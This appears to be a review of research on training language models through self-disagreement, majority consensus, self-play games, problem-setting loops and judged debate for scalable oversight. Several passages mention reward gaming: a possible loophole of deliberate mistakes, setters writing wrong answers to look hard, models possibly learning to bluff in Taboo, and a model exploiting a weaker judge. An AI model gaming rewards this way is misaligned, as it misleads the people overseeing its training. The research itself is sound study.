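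Removing the comparison with the generators lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. A small effect is to be expected, because the generators' accuracy on a question is the same whichever answer the critic gives. Subtracting that accuracy from the critic's reward can make learning steadier but does not change which answer gets the highest reward. Pulici and colleagues did not compare their method with voting at an equal budget.

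### Better first answers, same surrender

A model that reads objections can also abandon a right answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) measured how often this happens, using 327 questions and 17 challengers. The challengers were 15 other models, a frozen copy of the original model, and the model itself. The model answered each question once, and every challenger argued against that answer. The model then judged whether the challenger's answer was correct before giving its own final answer.

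In some cases the model started out right and the challenger was wrong, so the model should have held its position. In others the model was wrong and the challenger was right, so it should have yielded. This table shows how often two models ended with the right answer in each case, before training and after two kinds of reinforcement learning:

| Model and training | First answer right (%) | Holds when it should (%) | Yields when it should (%) | Final answer right (%) |
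|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.2 | 53.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on accuracy | 71.0 | 50.0 | 83.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own opposition | 72.9 | 88.9 | 53.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 40.1 | 25.1 | 93.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on accuracy | 57.8 | 21.1 | 92.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on its own opposition | 58.4 | 89.5 | 55.4 | 67.4 |

The original models mostly gave in, whether the challenger was right or wrong. Training on accuracy improved their first answers but not their final ones. Ordinary training scores a model as soon as it answers, so the reward is the same whether the model would defend that answer or drop it at the first objection.

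Training a model for accuracy can make it more likely to abandon right answers when challenged. Over 290 steps of accuracy training, the share of Qwen3-8B's first answers that were right rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, but the share of those right answers it gave up under challenge also rose, from 31.8% to 38.9%. The second share fluctuated between checkpoints, but its upward trend across 30 checkpoints was statistically significant.

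### A reward for ruling on the objection

Abbasloo and Cheng call their alternative Self-Disagreement. The model first writes an answer, called the thesis. In a separate context, the same model writes an antithesis, which must dispute the thesis even if the thesis looks correct. The model then returns to its first role, judges whether the antithesis has the right answer, and gives a final answer, called the synthesis.

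The model never sees the known solution while it writes any of these. It also earns nothing for the antithesis, so it has no incentive to write weak objections that are easy to dismiss. A program checks the other three parts and calculates

reward = β × (synthesis right) + 0.4 × (verdict right) + (thesis right) − 0.5 × (gave up a right answer) − 0.5 × (resisted a right objection)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. The multiplier β is 2 when the thesis and antithesis are both wrong, since the model then has to find a new answer, and 1 otherwise. (There are also penalties for answers in the wrong format.) The main cases work out as follows:

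| Thesis | Antithesis | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Accepts the objection and switches | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts the objection and switches | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects the objection and keeps its answer | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rejects the objection and finds the right answer | 2.4 |

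The reward is 1.9 higher for holding correctly or yielding correctly than for the corresponding mistake, so it does not favour either habit in itself. But when Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for resisting a right objection from 0.5 to 2, the model held 5.3 points less often and yielded 6.5 points more often.

The last row creates a possible loophole, because a model could make a deliberate mistake, correct it, and receive as much reward as one that was right throughout. The models do not seem to have learned to do this, since their first answers improved during training.

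Self-debate training also checks the model's second attempts, but it does not require a verdict on the other solution and has no separate penalty for abandoning a right answer. It pairs independent attempts at the problem, whereas the antithesis attacks a specific answer.

### Judgement or stubbornness

After Self-Disagreement training, Qwen3-8B kept a correct answer when challenged in 88.9% of cases, up from 53.3%, but accepted a correct objection in only 53.3%, down from 84.1%. Some of its improvement therefore came from changing its answer less often. This is a good strategy for Qwen on these questions because its first answer was right more often than not. If the trained model had ignored every challenger, it would have scored 72.9%, its accuracy on first answers. Taking the challenges into account raised its score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.0 points for Gemma-2 9B.

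Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether the trained model was more accurate only because it switched answers less often. They gave the original and trained models the same first answers and objections from an outside model. They then adjusted the original model's probabilities in favour of its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. The trained model was still 4.4 to 12.4 points more accurate, depending on the model and the challenger, so it had also become better at recognising which objections to accept.

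The training mainly improved the Qwen model's choice between two existing answers. When the thesis and antithesis were both wrong, the trained model still rarely found the right answer, doing so 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the original.

The advantage lasted when the model challenged itself repeatedly. Over three rounds, the trained Qwen model gave the right answer every time on 70.0% of questions, compared with 50.2% for the original. For Gemma the figures were 48.1% and 6.5%.

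### Whether the trained model gains by arguing with itself

On nine public benchmarks, each model answered, wrote its own objection and then gave a final answer. The average accuracy before and after this internal argument was:

| Model | Before the argument (%) | After the argument (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 27.0 | 19.9 |
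| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Abbasloo and Cheng's main result for Qwen is that training raised its accuracy after the argument from 50.0% to 55.9%. But the trained model's first answers were already right 55.6% of the time. Arguing with itself had made the original model less accurate. Training removed that harm, and arguing then improved on the first answers by only 0.3 percentage points. The method is therefore more useful for preparing a model to face objections from other people or programs than for helping it settle its own doubts.

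Sampling more answers did not fix the original Qwen model. A majority vote among 64 of its final answers scored 52.2%, below the 53.3% the model scored with a single answer before the argument. When Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the objections, the model kept a right answer in 30.6% of cases with one sample but only 21.6% with a vote among 64, because voting amplified its tendency to give in. These votes counted only answers written after an objection, so a vote among 64 first answers would be a fairer test of whether arguing is worth the computation.

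The content of the objections mattered during training. Replacing them with a fixed complaint that the solution was "not framed rigorously" cut the gain over the original Qwen model from 5.9 to 2.7 points. That complaint proposed no answer, so the model also could not learn when to give up its own. Objections from the larger Qwen3-14B produced a gain of 5.1 points, no better than the gain from the model's own objections.

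The results cover questions with checkable answers. When a dispute is about an essay or a policy, there is no known correct answer to score the verdict against.

### When agreement replaces the answer key

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, which needs no known solutions. Three copies of the model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers once. The majority answer then counts as correct, and training makes the solutions that reached it more likely and the others less likely.

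They tried several ways of doing this. One of the most effective was direct preference optimisation, which compares a majority solution y⁺ with a minority solution y⁻:

loss = −log σ{ β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] }

Here π is a solution's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β (unrelated to the multiplier in Self-Disagreement) sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the majority solution gains probability relative to the minority one, whether or not the majority solution is right.

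Training raised the accuracy of a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K and from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model's accuracy after debate rose from 74.0% to 81.9% on GSM8K and from 32.8% to 59.7% on MATH. Copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also agreed more often, with the share of GSM8K debates that ended unanimously rising from 13.4% to 43.4%.

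Some of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit. The original models often reached the limit before they reached a conclusion. The small Qwen model scored 3.8% on CommonsenseQA before training, far worse than random guessing, which suggests that most of its responses contained no readable answer. After training on maths, it scored up to 63.4%. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without the limit.

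They also compared labels from debate with labels from a vote on the copies' first answers. With preference optimisation, debate labels raised the Llama model's accuracy on MATH by 17.1 points, and vote labels raised it by 3.7. On GSM8K the gains were 18.2 and 12.9 points. The comparison gives debate some advantage, because a debate generates twice as many answers per question and the model also read other copies' reasoning during training. The small Qwen model did slightly better with another method that used vote labels.

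Training on known solutions was not clearly better than training on majority labels. When the Llama model was trained with a simple reward for matching the label, its accuracy on MATH after debate was 48.6% with known solutions and 44.8% with majority labels. On GSM8K, it was 83.2% and 84.2%, respectively. The majority is right often enough on such problems that most of the training rewards correct answers.

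The majority answer can be wrong on individual questions. In one example, three copies of a model were asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it has travelled 100 miles on 4 gallons of petrol. Two copies answered 48 miles, the third correctly worked out 300, and the group settled on 48. Training on majority labels would reward the two wrong solutions and penalise the right one. With an answer key, the model could learn from the same disagreement to prefer the correct solution over a more popular mistake.

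A few wrong labels don't necessarily cause lasting harm. After a round of training, all three copies answered 300, presumably because most labels on similar problems were right. But the method cannot detect when most labels are wrong, and Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that it could amplify a model's existing biases.

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that 39.1% of debates across six benchmarks split two to one, and that the minority was right in 25.5% of those, or about one debate in ten overall. The effect on preference optimisation could be greater than the overall rate suggests, because the method learns only from groups that disagree. A unanimous group has no minority solution to compare with. If the minority were right as often in the debates used for training, about a quarter of the two-to-one splits would teach the model to prefer a wrong solution to a right one.

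These lost answers are hard to recover afterwards. *Minority Sentinel* describes a classifier that reads the record of a debate and decides whether to overturn the majority. The classifier made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 10. Asking a language model to judge the same debates lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

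## Games a model plays against itself during training

Self-debate training and Self-Disagreement both start from problems with known solutions. In other kinds of self-play, which don't need known solutions, a model can play a game against a copy of itself, or write problems and then try to solve them. These methods change the model's weights during training, before anyone asks the finished model a question, whereas the Consensus Game adjusts probabilities for one question without changing the weights.

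### What Go has and language lacks

The idea comes from board games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, describe how programs of this kind learn. Before each move, the program tries out many continuations, guided by a neural network's estimate of which moves look promising. The network then learns to predict what the search favoured, so the next search starts from better estimates. In the basic version, the network's new target for a move is

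target(move) = trials that began with this move / all trials

If the network gave a move a 20% chance but 30 of 50 trials began with it, the new target is 60%. The network can also learn from the game's result.

This works because the rules of Go fit in a short program that can tell which moves are legal and who has won. A network that misjudges a position loses games because of it, however confident it was. An argument between two copies of a language model has no comparable rules for deciding who wins. If the model itself picks the winner, it may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. Molfetta and colleagues argue more generally that when a learner helps produce its training data, the quality of that data depends on the learner's current errors.

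Ordinary questions have no rule for deciding who wins, and researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to use a game whose winner a program can determine, in the hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. The other is to keep ordinary questions and find a substitute for the rule.

### A word game with a winner

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. One player, the attacker, receives a secret word and tries to get the other, the defender, to use it by accident. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but loses by using it. The defender gets one guess at the word, and wins if it is right or loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won after five turns, the game is a tie. A program decides the result by searching the text for the word and its variants, such as plurals.

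Suppose the word is "umbrella". If the attacker asks what people carry in the rain, the defender will probably guess the word. The attacker might do better to ask what to pack for a week in Scotland and wait for the defender to include an umbrella in the list.

The attacker's total reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the defender's is the opposite. Later turns get larger shares of the total because they affect the result more. Each turn's share is 0.8 times the next turn's, so in a three-turn win the shares are about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41.

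The small open models of the time could not reliably follow the rules, so they first learned to imitate GPT-4, which had played both sides of one game for each of 30,000 words. Each model then played against a copy of itself, using a list of 50,000 words, and training made the winners' turns more likely. Cheng and colleagues left out the losers' turns because penalising them made training unstable and could damage the model's general use of language. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples. They ran this cycle of play and training three times.

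These are the average scores (geometric means) on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning:

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Instruction examples only, best result | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then one cycle of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three cycles of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

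The full procedure raised the two averages by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but only part of that gain came from self-play. After one cycle, the self-play models scored 0.5 and 0.3 points higher than models that had imitated GPT-4 and then trained on instruction examples. Two more cycles added 0.9 and 0.7 points. Baichuan's score on MMLU fell from 59.0% to 57.8%.

It is also unclear how much the opponent mattered. Cheng and colleagues tried two guessing games in which the players do not compete, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. After self-play, LLaMA averaged 47.8 with Twenty Questions and 48.8 with Guess My City, both lower than with no training. They conclude that competition helps. But with Twenty Questions, the drop came from imitating GPT-4's games, which lowered the average to 46.4. Self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, almost as much as the first cycle of Taboo did. With Guess My City,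 self-play lowered the average by 0.7 points, a drop that Cheng and colleagues attribute to the game's narrow range of topics.

Adversarial Taboo rewards trickery as well as reasoning. Cheng and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models learned to bluff or cheat.

### Tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation

*SPIRAL* (2025) uses three games that demand different skills. Tic-tac-toe requires a player to spot threats on a board. Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, requires a player to make decisions without seeing the opponent's card. In a simple negotiation game, each player has to work out the other's preferences. All three games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The reward comes only at the end of a game.

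One model plays both sides, and its prompt tells it which side it is on. Since some positions are easier to win from than others, training compares each reward with the usual one for that side:

advantage = reward − average reward for this role in this game

If a win in tic-tac-toe is worth 1 and the first player averages 0.4, a win for the first player has an advantage of 0.6. The second player then averages −0.4, so a win for the second player has an advantage of 1.4. Without subtracting each player's average, the model could get credit for having moved first.

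Training on these games improved performance by up to 10% on eight reasoning benchmarks, across four models from the Qwen and Llama families. It also worked better than training the models to imitate 25,000 games by expert players. The researchers believe the games teach habits that are also useful in mathematics, such as calculating expected values. In Kuhn poker, a player who must pay 1 to compete for a pot of 3 should pay if the chance of winning is above 25%, and many probability problems require the same kind of calculation.

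As a control, the researchers trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The control model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning 50% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself. The researchers take this to mean that the control model had learned to exploit one opponent, while the self-play model still faced a real challenge. The win rates alone don't establish either claim, because a model can also beat a fixed opponent more often by becoming a better player, and a model that has stopped learning will also win about half its games against its recent self. The benchmark scores are better evidence because they measure what the model can do outside the games.

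### Problems that the solver gets right half the time

In the second design, the model sets problems instead of playing a game. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of a base model, a setter and a solver, and train them in turn:

1. The setter writes maths problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The success rate is the share of answers that match the most common one. Training rewards the setter for problems with a success rate close to a half.
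2. The setter writes 8,000 new problems. A program keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
3. The solver trains on these problems. An answer earns 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The cycle starts again with the improved solver.

If p is the success rate, the setter's reward in R-Zero is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar problems. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use a different formula with its peak in the same place:

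reward = exp{ −[p × (1 − p) − 0.25]² / 0.02 }

Absolute Zero, an earlier system in which a model sets itself programming tasks, instead gives more reward for harder problems, at 1 − p. The three rewards compare as follows:

| Success rate | R-Zero | SPICE | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
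| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The success rate means something different in each system. In R-Zero it measures only agreement among the solver's answers, so a rate of 0.1 means the solver gave ten different answers. In SPICE it measures how often the solver's answer matches one taken from a document.

The reason to aim for a half is that, as in self-debate training, the solver learns nothing from a problem when all its answers earn the same reward. The variance of the reward is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. Huang and colleagues cite a result that connects this to how much the solver has left to learn:

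distance from the best solver ≥ p × (1 − p) / (2β²)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly training discourages change. This is only a lower bound, and it is the same at a success rate of 0.1 as at 0.9, even though a solver that usually fails has more to learn than one that usually succeeds. It therefore supports avoiding extreme success rates but does not prove that 0.5 is best.

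In this design, the model's uncertainty determines what it practises. A five-to-five split in its answers makes a question valuable for training, though it is a problem for anyone who needs an answer immediately. Answers can also split because the question is ambiguous. Suppose the setter asks, "A 100-metre fence has a post every ten metres. How many posts does it have?" The answer is 11 if the fence is straight and 10 if it forms a closed loop. A solver split evenly between these answers would earn the setter the maximum reward, but practice could not reveal which fence the setter meant.

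R-Zero improved all four models that Huang and colleagues tested. These are their average scores on seven maths benchmarks, with a control in which the setter had no training:

| Model | Before training (%) | Untrained setter (%) | Full R-Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

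Training the setter accounted for about two-thirds of the 4B Qwen model's gain but only a third of the 8B model's. Removing the penalty for similar problems lowered the 4B model's score by more than three points. In a separate comparison, the 4B model reached about 49% with either R-Zero or human-labelled problems, and up to 51.3% with both.

### When the model also supplies the answer key

R-Zero uses the solver's own majority vote as its only answer key, and its setter looks for questions on which that vote is close. Wang and colleagues found that answers that win narrowly are less often correct, so the answer key becomes less reliable as the setter gets better at finding these questions.

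Huang and colleagues measured this by having a stronger model check the majority answers. With GPT-4o as the checker, 79% were right in the first cycle, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A larger check with Gemini gave lower figures. The table shows these for Qwen3-4B-Base, alongside a version in which one model with a single set of weights both set and solved the problems:

| Cycle | Separate models: maths score (%) | Separate models: key correct (%) | One model: maths score (%) | One model: key correct (%) |
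|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

With separate models, the score rose for three cycles and then fell sharply, while with one model it fell after the first cycle. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident about problems it sets itself.

Errors in the answer key cannot fully explain the decline. The 4B solver was still improving in the third cycle, when about half its key was wrong. A 0.6B model began to decline after the first cycle, when 71% of its key was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its own biases.

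### Taking the answers from outside

SPICE gets its answer key from documents. The setter reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. Both roles use the same weights, as in the version of R-Zero that declined fastest, but here the setter has information the solver lacks.

One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the setter generated a question that only required finding the Moon's diameter in the passage. Later it generated one about an alien moon, 3,475 km in diameter and 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star 1,391,000 km wide during an eclipse. The question was how far away the star is. The moon and star must look the same size, so the answer is 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. The closest option was 149.6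 million, the distance given in the passage.

The document doesn't guarantee that the question is sound. The passage contains the figure 149.6 million km, but the setter had to invent a situation in which that figure is correct.

Setter and solver both improved during training. When Liu and colleagues kept the solver fixed, its success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the setter's questions became harder. When they kept the setter fixed, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85%. They also ran the competing methods themselves and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks of maths and general reasoning:

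| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | OctoThinker-3B (%) | OctoThinker-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Fixed setter with 32 billion parameters | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

Comparing the trained models with each other is more informative than comparing them with the untrained model. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 72.6% on GSM8K in these tests but 87.8% in tests by Huang and colleagues. Differences in prompts or scoring probably explain the gap, so some of the apparent gain from training may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

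Two experiments with the 4B model help explain SPICE's lead. The model scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. With documents, it scored 44.9% using SPICE's reward formula for the setter, 43.6% using R-Zero's and 40.7% using Absolute Zero's.

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a setter rewarded only for difficulty can also win by supplying wrong answers to its own questions, which the solver will never match. In their system, the setter starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts from which to build a question. The solver must first answer the question using only the documents the setter found, mixed with some irrelevant ones. If it succeeds, the question counts, and the solver then tries to answer it through its own searches. The first step removes many faulty questions, but a question with several right answers can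 still pass if the setter's documents mention only the intended answer.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) also relies on search to train a setter and a solver that begin as the same model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to guide the setter.

### New ability or more reliable ability

A model's score can rise because it solves problems that used to be beyond it, or because it more reliably solves problems it already got right occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this is

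pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise a model's average score while making it less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second only 2%. With one sample per problem, its average score rises from 30% to 46%. With a hundred samples per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both at least once, but the trained model has only an 87% chance of solving the second.

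In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found a milder version of this pattern. They tested two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on programming and competition maths before and after training with Absolute Zero. Self-play helped when each model had only a few attempts, but the original models did better with many attempts. This last difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that self-play destroyed any abilities. The overall results suggest that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

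Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that Absolute Zero cannot produce solutions to which the original model gave zero probability. This rules out little, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. The practical limit is that training can't reward a solution that is never sampled. Easier problems could still prepare a model for harder ones, but the tests with many attempts found no clear sign that this had happened.

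Replacing Absolute Zero's reward for proposing tasks with one that peaks when the model solves a task half the time, much like R-Zero's, lowered final accuracy by 2%. A similar change raised accuracy in SPICE. Absolute Zero checks its answers by running code, while SPICE takes them from documents, so the best level of difficulty may depend on the rest of the system.

If the limit comes from the model's own samples, one remedy is to have separate networks play the games, because they can supply good moves that the language model would rarely find. Molfetta and colleagues trained such networks on board games and turned records of their searches into text. Each record explains the chosen move, along with an alternative and a likely reply where available. A program replays the moves to check them. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these records, without any maths problems. Its average on six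 maths benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The higher maths average doesn't show whether the model gained new mathematical abilities or became better at using the ones it had. The size of the gain varied between models.

### Better answers without an argument

After self-play training, a model usually answers questions alone. R-Zero and SPICE mostly evaluated models on one greedy answer per question, or on the average score of 32 separate samples for the hardest sets, with no opponent or vote. If a model used to answer a fence-post question sometimes with 10 and sometimes with 11, and now always answers 11, the uncertainty was removed during training and not by comparing the two answers when the question was asked.

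Training can also teach a model habits that help it resolve doubts within its reasoning trace. Early in training, SPICE's solver answered the question about the alien moon by guessing that stars are "maybe 1000 times farther" than moons, and it chose the wrong option. Later, it set up the right equation, solved it and checked the result. This is only one example, and the solver did not consider an opposing view in its check.

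R-Zero rewards the solver for matching its own majority answer, so in effect it trains a single sample to resemble the result of a vote. The untrained model's vote would therefore be a natural baseline for the trained model's single answer. On GSM8K, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 87.8% to 92.1%. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than that from a vote among five samples in tests by Choi and colleagues. The models differ, so this doesn't show which method is better, but a gain of this size may not require training. Voting requires generating five answers to every question, whereas the computation used for training is spread over all the questions the model later answers.

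Self-play may also reduce the variety of answers available to a later vote or debate. Chae and colleagues found that the models' word choices became more predictable during training, especially when they were solving problems. If their final answers also become more alike, a vote has fewer alternatives to count, and copies of a model in a debate are less likely to start with different answers worth arguing for.

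## One model argues both sides before a judge

An argument in ordinary language needs a judge to decide who won, whereas a program can score a game of Go. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through judged debates. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. They wanted to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult to check directly, a problem now known as scalable oversight.

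The copies compete, and either can gain only at the other's expense. If the judge picks the first copy with probability p, the first copy's reward is p and the second's is 1 − p. A copy can therefore win by pointing out a mistake in its opponent's answer. In the cooperative debates of Du and colleagues, by contrast, each copy looks for the right answer and loses nothing by adopting another copy's.

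Cooperative debates usually stop after a fixed number of rounds and settle the answer by vote, but Irving and colleagues want a judged debate to continue until one side has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. In their example, one debater suggests Alaska for a holiday and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The first debater can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

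The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, the best strategy for both copies is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question and each kind of judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later described formal debates in which the side with the correct answer always has the higher expected reward, even when its computing time is limited.

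A model trained this way can answer a question without debating it first, because training has already rewarded answers that withstand an opponent's arguments.

### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose one debater claims there are seven. It must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to seven. It says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Its opponent challenges the second figure, so the first debater splits that into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. The opponent challenges the claim about 9 to 12. After two more splits, the dispute depends on whether 9 is prime, and the judge only has to know that 3 × 3 = 9. With a million numbers, the debaters would need about twenty splits, and the judge would still test only one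 number.

A judge who can only check a proposed solution in a reasonable time can settle problems in a class called NP. In theory, a debate with perfect play on both sides lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes finding the winner of a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe.

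Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing six pixels in total, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the other program didn't have to name its digit in advance, so about half the gain came from that requirement.

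### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with language models. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotes really came from it. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

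| Judge | No help (%) | Single adviser (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The researchers made some debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges were more accurate after debates between these debaters, because the method helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. With a single adviser, the method helped more when the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

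These results come from models that are now obsolete, and they depend on the judge being unable to read the story. Debate conveyed the missing information fairly well, but the model judge was right only 75.6% of the time after a debate, compared with 92.5% when it could read the story itself.

### Debaters trained by self-play

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but mostly did not change the debaters' weights. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about the same kind of hidden story. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A version of GPT-4-Turbo judged the finished debate in each branch, and its confidence in the model's side became the score for the speech. Training then made higher-scoring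 speeches more likely, without using an answer key.

The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated a copy of itself than when the untrained version did. The researchers also trained a single adviser to persuade the judge. Training raised its success rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained adviser tended to quote less and repeat itself more.

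Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% of the time with a single adviser. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two advisers, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Most of the nine-point difference therefore comes from hearing both sides, and at most two points come from the debaters' chance to answer each other. The judge was just as accurate after debates with only one turn, which leave no room for a reply. At least with debaters of this size, the results show little sign that debaters refute each other's arguments, as the original proposal requires.

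An opponent may matter more when the judge's verdict also trains the model to solve problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker Gemini model judged a stronger one's answers to maths problems. When the stronger model trained alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic arguing against it, the model reached a higher accuracy, and the judge stayed reliable throughout training. But the critic can also learn to exploit the judge unless the training constrains it.

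### People and models judge the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates without a hidden passage. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the country funded research into such flights and then decided they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

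Each judge first chose a statement and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then read the debate and did both again. Across five experiments, 507 people took part. They were not experts, and the instructions told them not to look anything up. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table compares the 92 people who judged alone and answered the same question twice with five proprietary models that received no instructions about what to believe:

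| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) | Changed from wrong to right (%) | Changed from right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 20.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
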